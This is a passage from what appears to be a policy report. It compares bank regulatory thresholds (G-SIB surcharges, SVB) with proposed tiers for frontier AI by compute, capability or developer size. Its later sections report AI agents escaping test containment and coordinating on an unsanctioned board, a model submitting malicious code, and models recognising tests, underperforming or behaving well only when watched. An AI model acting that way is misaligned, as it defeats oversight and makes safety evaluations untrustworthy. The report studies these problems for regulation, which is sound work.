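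Economic growth explains only a small part of that change. In dollar terms, the US economy grew by about 37 percent between 2010 and 2018, and a threshold that kept pace would have risen from $50 billion to about $69 billion. The rest of the increase reflected a judgement that mid-sized banks were less dangerous than Congress had assumed in 2010.

In 2019 the Federal Reserve and two other agencies sorted banks with at least $100 billion in assets into four categories, and the Federal Reserve summarises the thresholds in its 2026 surcharge proposal. A stress test estimates whether a bank could survive a severe recession. The main liquidity rule requires banks to hold enough cash and easily sold assets to cover 30 days of heavy withdrawals.

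| Category | US banks covered | Main duties |
|---|---|---|
| I | G-SIBs | Surcharge, yearly stress tests, full liquidity rules |
| II | $700 billion or more in assets, or $75 billion or more in cross-border activity | Yearly stress tests, full liquidity rules |
| III | $250 billion or more in assets, or $75 billion or more in short-term wholesale funding, nonbank assets or off-balance-sheet exposure | Yearly stress tests, full or slightly reduced liquidity rules |
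| IV | Other banks with $100 billion or more in assets | Stress tests every two years; reduced liquidity rules, or none if the bank has little short-term wholesale funding |

The extra measures were meant to identify banks that were riskier than their size suggested. None of them counted uninsured deposits as such, and those turned out to be the main weakness of Silicon Valley Bank.

### Silicon Valley Bank

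Silicon Valley Bank (SVB) served mainly technology companies and their investors. It tripled in size in two years, to $211 billion in assets at the end of 2021, and was in category IV. It had put much of its customers' money into long-term bonds, which lost value when interest rates rose in 2022.

Better Markets (2026), a US non-profit that campaigns for stricter financial regulation, notes that more than 94 percent of Silicon Valley Bank's deposits were uninsured. On March 9, 2023, after the bank announced a loss on bonds it had sold, customers withdrew more than $40 billion. They were trying to withdraw another $100 billion the next day, when regulators closed the bank.

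That April, the Federal Reserve published its review of the failure, led by Michael Barr, then its vice chair for supervision. The review found that SVB's managers had failed to control basic risks, and that supervisors had underestimated the problems and acted too slowly on those they found. It also concluded that the 2019 rules and a shift towards less assertive supervision had made oversight less effective. The full liquidity standard would have applied to SVB under the earlier rules, and the review estimated that the bank's liquid assets in February 2023 would have fallen about 17 percent short of it. Stricter rules might not have prevented the failure, the review concluded, but they would probably have made the bank more resilient.

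Michelle Bowman, then a Federal Reserve governor and now in Barr's former job, called for an independent review. She argued that the failed banks' unusual business models did not justify tougher rules for a broad range of other banks.

The older rules also had gaps. The main scenario in the Federal Reserve's 2022 stress test had interest rates staying low, so it would not have revealed the danger from rising rates. Banks in every category could ignore losses on bonds they intended to hold until repayment. At SVB these losses came to about $15 billion, almost as much as its capital. A liquidity rule designed for a month of withdrawals would have helped little when customers tried to take out about four-fifths of all deposits in two days.

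These are good reasons to doubt that the old rules would have saved SVB once the run began. They are a weaker defence of the 2019 rules, because under the old rules a bank short of liquid assets would have had to fix the problem or explain it to supervisors well before March. The lighter rules probably removed an early warning, but bad management and slow supervision contributed more to the failure.

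### How the surcharge proposal would work

With the largest US banks, the Federal Reserve has the opposite problem, a formula that became stricter because nobody updated it. Under the second US method for calculating G-SIB surcharges, which uses fixed coefficients, the eight banks' combined score rose by 18 percent between the end of 2019 and the end of 2024, while their score relative to worldwide totals fell by 3 percent. In March 2026 the Federal Reserve proposed to treat the gap as drift and divide the coefficients by 1.2:

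1.18 ÷ 0.97 ≈ 1.2

After that, it would adjust the coefficients every year in line with nominal GDP, which rises with both inflation and real growth:

index = average GDP in the latest three calendar years ÷ average GDP in the three years used as the starting point

Suppose the rule takes effect in 2027, and GDP is $30 trillion in 2024, $31 trillion in 2025, $32 trillion in 2026 and $34 trillion in 2027. The index for 2028 would be:

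(31 + 32 + 34) ÷ (30 + 31 + 32) = 1.043

The Federal Reserve would then divide the coefficients by 1.043. GDP grew by more than 6 percent in the final year of this example, but the three-year average smooths out part of the jump. The table shows the effect on a bank that starts with 600 points and a surcharge of 3.1 percent under the proposed narrower bands.

| Growth in the bank's activities | New score | New surcharge |
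|---|---|---|
| None | 600 ÷ 1.043 = 575 | 3.0% |
| 4.3 percent | 600 | 3.1% |
| 8 percent | 600 × 1.08 ÷ 1.043 = 621 | 3.2% |

A bank that grows at the same rate as the economy keeps the same surcharge. If average GDP fell, the Federal Reserve would leave the coefficients unchanged so that banks would not need more capital during a downturn.

The proposal would also make window-dressing harder. The Federal Reserve has noticed that banks' scores tend to cluster just below the thresholds, especially at year-end. G-SIBs would therefore report daily averages for many indicators and monthly averages for those harder to measure, such as Level 3 assets.

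The Federal Reserve estimates that the changes together would cut surcharges by an average of 0.4 percentage points. The eight banks' combined requirement would fall by $23 billion, or 10 percent. For two of them, the method based on worldwide totals would produce the larger surcharge and so limit the reduction.

### Choosing what to index to

The Federal Reserve also estimated the effect of three other ways to update the coefficients. Each row includes the rest of the proposal's changes.

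| Basis for updating the coefficients | Fall in combined second-method scores | Average fall in surcharge |
|---|---|---|
| Gap between the two methods since 2019 (the proposal) | 22% | 0.4 points |
| Consumer prices since 2015 | 30% | 0.6 points |
| Latest worldwide banking totals | 17% | 0.3 points |
| Scores of large banks outside the G-SIB group | 33% | 0.7 points |

All four are defensible ways to correct for drift, yet the largest average cut is more than twice the smallest. Indexing to consumer prices would at first cut surcharges more than indexing to GDP, because prices have risen 34 percent since December 2015. But GDP has grown about two percentage points a year faster than consumer prices over the past decade, so indexing to GDP would eventually lower the coefficients more.

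In a statement published by the Federal Reserve (2026), Governor Christopher Waller supported indexing the surcharge to GDP. He noted that the accompanying capital proposals would index their thresholds to consumer prices instead. A bank that grew as fast as the economy would therefore keep the same surcharge score but could still cross thresholds elsewhere in the capital rules.

### Objections from both sides

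Better Markets says surcharges should rise. It wants the Federal Reserve to keep the present coefficients and index them only from now on, because it thinks the banks' growth since 2020 has made their failure more dangerous. At the end of 2025, G-SIBs had core capital equal to 6.8 percent of their assets, compared with 10.9 percent at community banks. The comparison supports its case for caution, though it doesn't adjust for how risky those assets are.

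The group also doubts that the 1.2 came from analysis. It quotes Bowman telling Congress in June 2026 that starting in 2019 was "the compromise that we were able to strike" with other board members. She said that starting in 2015 would have lowered capital to a level that made some of them uncomfortable. The proposal partly addresses this objection, since the gap between the two methods is also about 20 percentage points when measured from 2014. The compromise probably affected the choice of measure more than the arithmetic. Adjusting for GDP or prices since 2015 would have produced a larger cut.

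Better Markets would accept indexing to GDP if the adjustment never exceeded 2 percent a year. It points out that the Dodd-Frank Act requires regulators to seek capital requirements that rise in good times, whereas an uncapped index would lower the coefficients fastest during a boom. But a 2 percent cap would bring back much of the drift. If GDP and a bank's activities both grew by 5 percent a year, a score of 600 would reach about 800 after ten years, and the surcharge would rise from 3.1 to 4.1 percent. Legislators who want more capital could get it more openly by raising the surcharge.

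Better Markets bases its most radical argument on the failure of Silicon Valley Bank (SVB). The government protected all of SVB's depositors, including the uninsured ones, because it feared wider damage, even though the bank's systemic importance score was about 19 points, below the 130 that makes a bank a global systemically important bank (G-SIB). Better Markets put SVB's score into the Federal Reserve's 2015 formula as the point where a failure becomes intolerable. Using this threshold, it calculated a capital surcharge for JPMorgan of 5.4 to 6.8 percent under the first method, which currently produces 2.5 percent.

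That is probably too much to conclude from one rescue. Customers were also pulling money out of other banks when SVB failed, so the government was responding to a wider panic as well as to the loss of one bank. The episode is stronger evidence that the score omits an important factor, how fast uninsured depositors can withdraw their money.

Large banks want a bigger cut than the Federal Reserve proposed. They argue that the adjustment should cover all the economic growth since 2012, the first year of data behind the coefficients. Nominal US GDP grew by about 80 percent between 2012 and 2024. For a bank whose score of 600 comes entirely from the activities concerned, the choice of divisor makes a large difference:

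| Adjustment | Score | Surcharge under the proposed bands |
|---|---|---|
| None | 600 | 3.1% |
| Divide by 1.2 | 500 | 2.6% |
| Divide by 1.8 | 333 | 1.8% |

The banks' position is consistent if the danger from a bank depends on its size relative to the US economy. It also assumes that the original surcharges were right, which Better Markets disputes.

The banks disagree about short-term wholesale funding. The current formula divides it by risk-weighted assets, so a bank with $200 billion of such funding scores 70 points if it has $1 trillion in risk-weighted assets, but 140 if it has $500 billion. The proposal would count only the amount of funding, so the bank would get the same score in either case.

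Volkova (2026) reported in *Clash of titans* that JPMorgan and Bank of America raised concerns about this change, while Goldman Sachs and Morgan Stanley backed it. JPMorgan and Bank of America have much larger risk-weighted assets, so they benefit more from the current formula. Better Markets also backs the change, arguing that the damage from a run depends on how much money leaves.

The proposal was not yet final at the start of December 2026, though the Federal Reserve expected to finish it soon. Walker noted that the reforms could shrink the record gap between US and Basel surcharges.

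### Other US bank thresholds

The surcharge is part of a broader effort to update US bank thresholds. In October, Berry (2026) reported in *Fed's Bowman unveils major overhaul of its bank supervision* that the Federal Reserve planned to let banks grow larger before tougher standards apply. Bowman has said that some thresholds have not changed in four decades and that this is hardest on small banks. According to EconoTimes, the Federal Reserve is developing a proposal to index the fixed-dollar thresholds in its own regulations every five years.

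Updating thresholds every five years is simpler to administer than updating them annually, but it lets them fall further behind economic growth between updates. If the economy grew by 5 percent a year, a threshold would be about 22 percent behind it just before each update.

The Federal Reserve cannot change thresholds that Congress wrote into law. U.S. Congress' *Tailoring and Indexing Enhanced Regulations Act of 2025* (2026), a bill that a House committee approved, would adjust many of those thresholds for past GDP growth. Indexing the 2018 thresholds from their present level would also make that year's much larger increase permanent, whatever Congress concludes about SVB.

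### When the danger itself changes

Indexing suits inflation because governments publish a measure of it, and because inflation changes the value of a dollar without changing what a bank does, so regulators don't have to reconsider which banks are dangerous. There is no comparable statistic for danger, and technology can require a threshold to move in the opposite direction from the economy. For example, online banking made runs faster, which was a reason to supervise some mid-sized banks more closely, but indexing the asset threshold to GDP would have kept raising it in those same years.

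Thresholds in physical units also become outdated as technology changes. The IAEA's significant quantities, for example, have stayed the same for decades even though designers can build a weapon with less plutonium. Sometimes the unit itself stops being useful. Once light aeroplanes could be fast and complex, no adjustment to the FAA's old weight limit would have helped, so the agency switched to counting passenger seats.

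Automatic indexing could delay this kind of correction, since a threshold that moves every year looks up to date. Regulators therefore need a separate way to reconsider the sorting variable, with a review deadline and the power to act sooner if an accident or new research reveals a danger the threshold misses. This matters more for AI because the technology changes much faster than in banking or aviation.

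## What AI tiers would measure: compute, capability or developer size

Lawmakers have mostly considered three measures for AI tiers: the compute used to train a model, the model's dangerous capabilities, and the size of the company that develops it. Each has a counterpart in an older regulatory regime, and each misses some developers who could cause serious harm.

### Borrowings from older regimes

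Anthropic loosely modelled its AI Safety Levels (ASLs) on biosafety levels when it published its first Responsible Scaling Policy in September 2023. ASL-1 was for systems with no meaningful risk of catastrophe, such as a chess program, and ASL-2 was for the chatbots of the time. ASL-3 was for models that would substantially increase the risk of catastrophic misuse, for instance by helping someone make a biological weapon. According to *Anthropic's RSP v3.0*, by the AI governance research centre GovAI, the company committed to pause development and deployment if it could not put the next level's safeguards in place in time. In May 2025 Anthropic applied ASL-3 safeguards to Claude Opus 4. It had not established that the model needed them but could no longer rule that out.

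The levels are less prominent now. Anthropic rewrote the policy in February 2026, and the version in force since July, *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2026), is organised around a safety roadmap, risk reports and external review. The levels are covered in an appendix called "Notes on ASLs". Anthropic wrote its own scale and could change it, whereas a laboratory cannot rewrite the federal biosafety manual. The underlying idea has still spread. *Common Elements of Frontier AI Safety Policies*, by METR, a non-profit that evaluates AI models, lists capability thresholds among the common elements of 12 companies' policies.

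Compute thresholds resemble the quantities of plutonium and uranium that trigger nuclear rules. Under the EU's AI Act, regulators presume that a general-purpose model poses systemic risk if its training took more than 10^25 FLOP. Its developer must then notify the European Commission, test the model, reduce serious risks, report serious incidents and protect the model against theft.

California's SB 53, in force since January 2026, has two tiers. A company that trains a model with more than 10^26 FLOP must publish a report when it releases the model and tell the state about critical safety incidents. If the company and its affiliates also had more than $500 million in revenue the year before, it must publish a plan for managing catastrophic risks and send the state summaries of the risks from using its models internally. New York's governor signed the RAISE Act in December 2025, after agreeing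 on amendments that would bring it closer to California's law. OpenAI's *A blueprint for a federal framework* describes both laws and Illinois's SB 315 as part of a harmonised approach among the states. Ziosi and colleagues (2026), in *Trust but Verify*, expect how California implements SB 53 to affect AI governance elsewhere in the United States and abroad.

Senator Mark Kelly, an Arizona Democrat, wants federal agencies to set AI hazard levels and the safeguards for each. His plan, *A Safety and Security Framework for Frontier AI*, would assign this work to the standards agency NIST, the Department of Energy's laboratories, and defence, intelligence and health agencies (announcement carried by Targeted News Service, November 17, 2026). The levels would cover weapons of mass destruction, cyberattacks and loss of control. The agencies would test the levels against real incidents and publish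 them within six months.

Kelly's framework cites both the Department of Energy's hazard categories and biosafety levels as models. The department calculates its thresholds from radiation doses, whereas biosafety committees judge each project. The framework also says that, for dangerous pathogens, the government defines the hazard and independent examiners verify the safeguards. That describes the select agent programme better than biosafety levels, which US institutions mostly assign and check themselves.

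Bengio, who co-chairs the UN's scientific panel on AI, called for licences when he addressed the Security Council on September 23, 2026. Stanciuc reported that Bengio also wanted compulsory liability insurance, and wanted companies to monitor and report all security incidents. Bengio named three threats: catastrophic misuse, loss of control and the concentration of power. A licensing law would probably need to set its tiers by more than one measure to address all three. Tests can help show whether a model could assist a terrorist, but the concentration of power depends more on who controls the model.

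### Compute as a proxy

A rule of thumb lets developers estimate training compute in advance:

training compute ≈ 6 × parameters × training tokens

Training compute can be estimated from the number of parameters (the numbers a model learns) and tokens (the fragments of text it learns from). Large training runs also need thousands of specialised chips, which are scarce and hard to hide. This makes compute practical for a regulator to measure, but it can be a poor guide to what a model can do.

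DeepSeek-V3, which a Chinese company released in December 2024, uses about 37 billion parameters for each token and learned from 14.8 trillion tokens:

6 × 37 billion × 14.8 trillion ≈ 3.3 × 10^24 FLOP

This is a third of the EU threshold and a thirtieth of California's. DeepSeek turned the model into R1 with comparatively little extra training. In January 2025, R1 roughly matched OpenAI's o1, then one of the best models available, on many maths and programming tests.

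Nobody has shown that models become dangerous at 10^25 or 10^26 FLOP. *Entity-Based Regulation in Frontier AI Governance* (Ball and Ramakrishnan, 2025) found no research linking the 10^26 threshold in SB 1047, a vetoed 2024 California bill, to catastrophic risk. Most of the bill's supporters meant the threshold as a rough way to catch the generation of models after GPT-4. The IAEA's significant quantities are disputed too, but they at least started from estimates of how much material a bomb needs.

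### How a capability falls below a threshold

Better algorithms let developers reach the same performance with less compute. Anson Ho and colleagues estimated in 2024 that the compute needed for a given level of performance in language models had halved about every eight months, with a plausible range of five to 14 months. If that continues, the time before a capability falls below a fixed threshold is:

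months = halving time × log2(compute needed at first ÷ threshold)

Grok 4 came out in July 2025 and was trained with an estimated 5 × 10^26 FLOP. The table shows how long it would take before a developer could train an equally capable model with compute below each threshold.

| Halving time | Below 10^26 (California) | Below 10^25 (EU) |
|---|---|---|
| 5 months | 12 months | 28 months |
| 8 months | 19 months | 45 months |
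| 14 months | 33 months | 79 months |

At the central rate, a model as capable as Grok 4 could escape California's threshold from about February 2027.

The calculation is only a rough guide. Ho and colleagues measured how well models predicted text, and dangerous abilities may not follow the same trend. Hans Gundlach and colleagues found in 2025 that much of the past improvement came from methods that help most at large scale, so developers with small budgets may benefit less. But AI systems that automate AI research could speed up the trend.

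Whether legislators should lower the threshold regularly depends on what they want it to cover. To keep covering the same capability for two years, at the eight-month halving rate, they would have to cut a threshold of 10^26 FLOP to about 1.3 × 10^25. To cover only the most advanced models, they would have to raise it to 1.6 × 10^27 if the largest training runs grew fourfold each year. The second figure is 128 times the first. If they leave the threshold unchanged, it will cover more and more models that are no longer at the frontier, while some models with the capability that originally worried them fall below it.

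### Reasoning, distillation and fine-tuning

OpenAI trained o1 to work through a problem before answering, and the model does better on many tasks with more time. A training threshold does not count the compute this uses each time someone runs the model. According to Ball and Ramakrishnan, the much smaller o1-mini outperformed many frontier models in maths and coding, but its training almost certainly took less than 10^26 FLOP. They think run-time compute and reasoning techniques are likely to contribute as much to frontier capabilities as training compute does.

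Distillation, in which a developer trains one model on another's answers, can take even less compute. In early 2025 Niklas Muennighoff and colleagues trained an open model with 32 billion parameters on 1,000 worked solutions from a Google model. The training took 26 minutes on 16 Nvidia H100 chips, or at most about 2.5 × 10^19 FLOP. The resulting model beat an early version of o1 on some competition maths problems. The extra training was far below any existing compute threshold, although the open model had already learned a great deal and skill at maths is not dangerous in itself.

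Lawmakers have tried to count some of the compute used after a model's initial training. SB 53 adds the compute from later fine-tuning and reinforcement learning to the total for the original training run. The version of the RAISE Act that New York's legislature passed in June 2025 covered models distilled from a frontier model if the compute cost more than $5 million. Muennighoff's team would have paid less than $100 for its compute at normal rental prices. In the EU, a company that modifies someone else's model generally takes on the duties of a developer only if the modification uses more than a third as much compute as the original training.

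Broader definitions are also harder to apply. Ball and Ramakrishnan ask whether developers should count the compute used to generate artificial training data, or the compute wasted when a run fails and restarts from an earlier point. If a model keeps learning while people use it, running it could count as training. They also imagine a regulated model that helps to discover a more efficient design, which the developer then uses to train a successor below the threshold. Regulators could answer these questions, but states might answer them differently, so a model could be covered in one state and exempt in another.

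### Models above the thresholds and signs of avoidance

Epoch AI had identified more than 30 models above 10^25 FLOP by June 2025. That year, Iyngkarran Kumar and Sam Manning forecast that 103 to 306 models would exceed the EU threshold by the end of 2028, and that 45 to 148 would exceed 10^26 FLOP.

Kumar and Manning also considered a moving threshold that would cover every new model whose training run was within a factor of ten of the largest so far. They expected it to cover a steady 14 to 16 models a year. Like the Basel Committee's worldwide totals, it would keep the regulator's workload manageable. But as the largest models grew, it would stop covering new models of a given size, even though they would be no safer than before.

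Little public evidence so far suggests that developers have kept models below a legal threshold to avoid duties, but this is only weak evidence that they haven't, because the data needed to detect it are scarce. Researchers detected bunching among banks by comparing many banks' reported figures, whereas leading AI developers rarely publish their training compute. There are also only a few dozen models, spread across several powers of ten in compute, which is too few to reveal a gap above a threshold.

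Developers can also have ordinary reasons to use less compute. Epoch AI estimated that OpenAI's GPT-5 took less training compute than the earlier GPT-4.5, probably because OpenAI was getting better returns from training methods applied after the main run. An outsider who saw only the compute figures could mistake this for an attempt to stay under a regulatory threshold.

The current duties may be too light to be worth avoiding. Writing a safety plan is cheap compared with a training run that costs hundreds of millions of dollars. A licence that a regulator could refuse would give developers a much stronger reason to stay below the threshold, so we may not learn much about a licensing regime from experience with the current laws.

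### Capability is closer to the danger

A capability threshold sorts models by what they could help someone do, or could do by themselves. It remains useful as algorithms improve, because a small, cheap model that can help a novice make a biological weapon belongs in the same tier as a large one that can. Kelly's framework would need capability measurements, since its levels cover specific dangers, but AI has no equivalent of the Department of Energy's dose calculation. Testing the levels against real incidents would help with dangers that have already appeared, but much less with new ones.

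Scientists mostly know how dangerous a natural pathogen is when they classify it, because doctors have seen what it does to patients. A new AI model has no such history. It can also become more capable after classification, for example when users connect it to new tools or find better ways to prompt it. Tom Davidson and colleagues reviewed such improvements in 2023 and found that most raised test scores as much as a fivefold increase in training compute would have. Some were equivalent to more than a twentyfold increase. Fine-tuning, where it was used, typically cost less than 1 percent as much as the original training.

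The result of a test also depends on how hard the testers try. Suppose a model completes a dangerous task in 20 percent of attempts. If a user can make ten independent attempts and recognise a success, the chance of at least one is:

1 − 0.8^10 = 89%

A threshold of 50 percent would put this model in the lower tier if testers allowed one attempt and in the higher tier if they allowed ten. A regulation would therefore have to specify the tools, time and number of attempts as well as the score. Some models also behave differently when they detect a test.

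Developers can reduce these problems by testing early, repeating the tests and leaving a margin for error. An earlier version of Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* required a preliminary assessment and, if necessary, a comprehensive one. A model needed the comprehensive assessment if it had four times the effective compute (a measure that also counts better algorithms) of the last model to receive one, or if six months of improvements in fine-tuning and similar methods had accumulated. Anthropic also accepted the burden of uncertainty when it applied ASL-3 protections to Claude Opus 4 before anyone had shown that the model had crossed the ASL-3 threshold. A regulator would need clear legal authority to require the same precaution from a company that disagreed.

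The timing of assessment is harder to fix. Ball and Ramakrishnan expect dangerous properties to emerge during training, when they are most difficult to assess. By the time a finished model is ready for testing, someone may have stolen it or the developer may already be using it internally. *The strongest AI bills yet* (Hashim, Irwin and Ford, 2026) compares three bills before the US Congress that differ on the timing of oversight. The MONITOR Act, introduced by Senator Adam Schiff, would require approval before a developer releases an advanced model. The draft SAFE AI Act would have government evaluators test models before developers use them internally as well as before release.

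The SAFE AI Act would also let CAISI, the federal centre that tests AI models, require companies to set and follow limits on the growth rate of capabilities or of the inputs used to develop them. These limits would apply to change instead of the level a model has reached, so they would not go out of date as a fixed score does. CAISI would still need a common scale for measuring that growth. Hashim and colleagues point out that most of the bill's provisions would take effect only after 18 months. At Ho's central rate, the compute needed for a given capability would fall almost fivefold in that time.

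### Regulating the developer instead of the model

Ball and Ramakrishnan propose applying frontier AI rules to companies above a certain size, measured for example by yearly spending on AI research or total compute. They expect this to cover five to ten firms in the United States. A company would find it hard to disguise a billion dollars of spending, and nobody would have to decide which experiments belong to which model. A regulator could also oversee practices that don't depend on any particular model, such as how the company protects secret algorithms or watches for sabotage by its own staff.

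Tiers based on developer size can also cover models used only internally. *FRONTIER Act Section by Section* (2026), from Rep. Trahan's office, summarises the July version of the third bill, which has since changed. Under that version, large frontier developers would have to report catastrophic risks even from models they used only internally. Very large ones would also have to retain a licensed outside organisation to assess their safeguards continuously.

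Drafters can anticipate some avoidance when they define spending. *The FRONTIER Act*, from Rep. Trahan's office, counts AI development expenditures regardless of how a company treats them in its accounts or tax returns, so a company could not reduce its counted spending by spreading a cost over several years. The definition also includes spending on security and evaluation, so a threshold based on it would give a company just below the line a small reason to cut safety work. Lawmakers could avoid this by excluding those items.

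Revenue is a worse measure of size than spending because a start-up can raise billions of dollars and train a frontier model before it sells anything. *Congress moves at tech pace* mentions Safe Superintelligence, a start-up valued at $32 billion with about 320 words on its website. Under SB 53, such a company could train a model of any size and stay out of the upper tier until its revenue passed $500 million.

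Spending thresholds also stop matching a fixed capability sooner than compute thresholds do, because algorithms improve while chips also get cheaper. If the compute needed for a capability halves every eight months and the compute a dollar buys doubles every 30 months, a capability that costs $500 million today will cost about $36 million in two years, which a company far below the size threshold could afford.

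This objection matters less if the aim is to discover new dangers. Konstantin Pilz, Lennart Heim and Nicholas Brown argue that the developers with the most compute will usually reach new capabilities first, even as efficiency improves. Rules for the largest firms could therefore give governments early warning, and perhaps a year or two to prepare before smaller developers catch up. The rules would not control those smaller developers once they had caught up.

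Splitting a company is easier to deal with, at least when the parts have the same owner. SB 53 adds up the revenue of affiliates, much as the G-SIB rules cover whole banking groups. According to *Congress moves at tech pace*, the FRONTIER Act would create a public register of large developers and make them disclose who ultimately owns them. As in banking, independent firms could still divide the work, with one preparing the data, another training the model and a third selling access to it.

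### Which combinations answer which objections

Suppose four developers each have a model that could help someone carry out a serious cyberattack. The last three columns show whether each would meet the EU's compute threshold, fall in California's upper tier, and meet a hypothetical threshold of $1 billion in yearly AI spending.

| Developer | Training compute | Revenue | AI spending | EU | California | Spending |
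|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Established company | 3 × 10^26 | $10 billion | $15 billion | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| Start-up with no product | 2 × 10^26 | None | $2 billion | Yes | No | Yes |
| Efficient developer | 4 × 10^24 | $50 million | $200 million | No | No | No |
| Small team that fine-tunes an open model | 3 × 10^25, almost all by the original developer | None | $100,000 | No | No | No |

A capability threshold would cover all four if a regulator knew about the models and tested them well, but the last two would be hard to find.

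California's upper tier excludes the start-up because a company must exceed both the compute and the revenue thresholds. This spares small firms the heaviest duties, but it also lets a developer avoid them by staying under either threshold. *House lawmakers introduce bipartisan AI kill switch bill*, from Rep. Lieu's office, describes a bill with a similar gap. The bill would generally cover systems that took more than $100 million of computing power to develop, at companies that earn at least $500 million a year from them. A powerful system that its developer used only internally might never earn that much.

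The Future of Life Institute, a non-profit that campaigns on AI risk, proposed in 2024 that crossing any one of several thresholds should be enough. If the thresholds were compute and spending, this rule would cover the start-up and be harder to avoid, since a developer would have to stay below both. It would also cover more harmless firms. Regulators could limit the burden on them by giving every developer that crosses a threshold only light duties at first, such as registration and a short set of tests, and basing heavier duties on the test results.

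The EU has the best existing approach to developers who build capable models with relatively little compute. The Commission can designate a model below 10^25 FLOP as a systemic risk, based on criteria that include its test results and number of users, and a developer above the threshold can argue that its model does not pose such a risk. Bank supervisors have a similar power to override a G-SIB score. The Commission can designate a model below the threshold only if it learns about the model, which is easier after release.

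A developer might also hide a large training run by dividing it among data centres. The campaign group ControlAI has proposed a licence for training runs above 10^25 FLOP and another for data centres that can perform more than 10^17 operations per second. A data centre at that limit would need more than three years at full speed to reach 10^25 FLOP, so the second licence would cover even facilities far too small for a frontier training run. But a developer could still rent ten data centres just below the limit and finish in about four months. To detect this, regulators would need to add up each customer's use across data centres.

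None of these combinations deals well with small teams. Once a developer has published a model's weights (its learned parameters), anyone with a few chips can modify the model, and no practical threshold for compute or size would identify them. A tiered regime can reliably act only before the original developer publishes the weights. Regulators would therefore have to assign the model to a tier based on what it could do after a determined person fine-tuned it, and testers would have to try that fine-tuning themselves.

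## Inspecting, containing and updating tiers for frontier AI

Once regulators assign a model to a tier, they have to know where it is, keep it contained during tests, be able to trust the results and revise the rules in time. Older regimes use methods that depend on the properties of plutonium, microbes and aircraft, and AI lacks several of those properties.

### Counting chips instead of weights

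Nuclear inspectors can look for missing plutonium. Someone who copies a model's weights leaves the original intact, so the developer's records still balance after the theft. Copying is also quick. A trillion-parameter model stored at one byte per parameter takes up a terabyte, which a 10-gigabit-per-second connection can transmit in about 13 minutes.

Regulators could count the chips instead. In *Domestic frontier AI regulation, an IAEA for AI, an NPT for AI*, Belfield (2024) proposes registering every advanced chip under a unique identity, recording each transfer and conducting random audits. Many of the steps in making AI chips are each carried out by only one to three companies, whereas the controlled nuclear goods he compares them with each have between six and 59 manufacturers.

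A regulator could even define a significant quantity of chips. An Nvidia H100 is rated at about 10^15 operations per second. If a developer achieves 40 percent of that for six months, each chip performs:

40% × 10^15 × 15.8 million seconds ≈ 6.3 × 10^21 FLOP

A developer would need about 16,000 of these chips to reach 10^26 FLOP in that time. Suppose a country has registered a million chips and 16,000 have gone missing. An auditor who asks to see 200 chosen at random has a 96 percent chance of finding at least one missing (1 − 0.984^200). At a plant the size of Rokkasho, the loss of one significant quantity of plutonium would show up in the yearly accounts only about 6 percent of the time. Chips are easier to account for because they are separate objects, so counting them involves almost no measurement error.

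Checking a chip's location does not show what it is being used for, so Belfield suggests usage reports and a technique in which auditors send coded challenges to random chips. A late answer may mean that the chip is busy with an unreported training run. The auditor learns only whether the chip is in use, which protects trade secrets.

Chip accounts can help detect new training runs but not stolen weights, because running a finished model takes far fewer chips than training it. The number of chips worth worrying about would also shrink. If the compute needed for a given capability keeps halving every eight months, then two years from now 2,000 chips could do what 16,000 do today. Belfield accepts that better algorithms, or training spread over many sites, would weaken his case.

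### Containing a model that can plan

Unlike a virus, an AI model can look for weaknesses in its containment. In July 2026, OpenAI agents taking a cybersecurity test broke into Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models. METR investigated and found that about 1,200 supposedly isolated agents had communicated on an unsanctioned message board, and that about 700 had joined the attack.

Anthropic, Meta and Google also disclosed that models under test had entered real organisations' systems. In four cases Anthropic reported by September, it had told the models they were in a simulation, but a configuration error connected them to the internet. The company judged that the models had recklessly discounted evidence that their surroundings were real.

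Anthropic's error resembles the anthrax incidents of 2014 and 2015, in which staff relaxed their precautions because they wrongly believed they had made the material safe. The attack on Hugging Face is harder to compare with a laboratory accident, because the AI agents looked for a way out and worked together. A better precedent for containing them is the security around Tier 1 select agents and Category I nuclear material, which is already designed to guard against an intelligent adversary who may have authorised access.

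The response to an escape would have to be much faster than the 15 minutes allowed for guards at a Tier 1 laboratory. OpenAI paused training and evaluation of its most capable models from September 20 to October 1, after a research model gained limited internet access. In *Managing frontier AI risk*, published that November, the company said frontier training now runs without live internet access and its strongest models continually test the containment. It can also stop a job's output within 35 seconds of a halt order. These changes are sensible, but they are too new to have much of a record, and OpenAI chose them itself. A licensing authority would need to test such barriers with its own attackers.

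### Tests that the model may recognise

Inspections can mislead when a product behaves differently under test. *Certified Safe* (2024), a proposal for licensing AI, recalls that Volkswagen installed software in 11 million vehicles that reduced emissions during laboratory tests but not in normal driving. Volkswagen did this deliberately, but an AI model could learn something similar without anyone intending it, since training may encourage models to behave well when tested, as Carpenter and Ezell warned in *An FDA for AI?* (2024).

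The UK AI Security Institute came across this problem when investigating a July 2026 test in which Anthropic's Claude Mythos 5 had submitted malicious code to a real software project. Newer Claude models attacked less often in replays of the test, but their output also stated more often that they were being tested. The lower attack rate could therefore reflect better behaviour, recognition of the test or both.

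A small calculation shows what this could do to a tier. Suppose a model misbehaves in 20 percent of real tasks. It recognises four tests out of five and always behaves well in those. Its measured rate is:

20% × 1/5 = 4%

If the higher tier starts at 10 percent, the regulator puts this model in the lower one.

A model that recognises a test can distort the results less easily when the test measures what it *can* do than when it measures what it chooses to do. To fool a capability test, the model has to underperform on purpose, and fine-tuning may bring out the hidden ability. Carpenter and Ezell also discuss examining a model's internal workings and testing it in realistic settings. A regulator could also raise the tier of any model that often recognises tests, on the grounds that its good results are weak evidence. But developers might then train models not to say when they have noticed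 a test, which would deprive examiners of useful information.

### Failure rates without a service record

Aviation's probability limits make sense partly because many aircraft of the same design fly for decades, and because engineers can build backups that fail independently. Copies of an AI model share the same weights and therefore the same flaws. Two monitors that each miss one attack in 100 will both miss about one in 10,000 if their failures are independent, but still one in 100 if they are copies of one model and miss the same attacks.

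AI developers can test faster than aircraft manufacturers because they can run thousands of copies of a model at once. To be 95 percent confident that a serious failure happens less than once in a million hours, testers need about three million hours without one. With 10,000 copies, that takes 300 hours, less than two weeks. But the result applies only to conditions like those in the test, and developers have to start again with each new version of the model.

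Testers must also know what counts as a failure. Drug regulators look for liver damage because they have decades of data on how drugs cause it. Carpenter and Ezell argue that AI could cause harms nobody has imagined, so regulators may be unable to list them, let alone assign them probabilities. They point out that US financial regulators ran stress tests before 2008 without including a severe enough fall in house prices. A measured failure rate may be good evidence about common, recognisable mistakes, but for catastrophes it would seem more precise than it is.

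### Years of revision and months of progress

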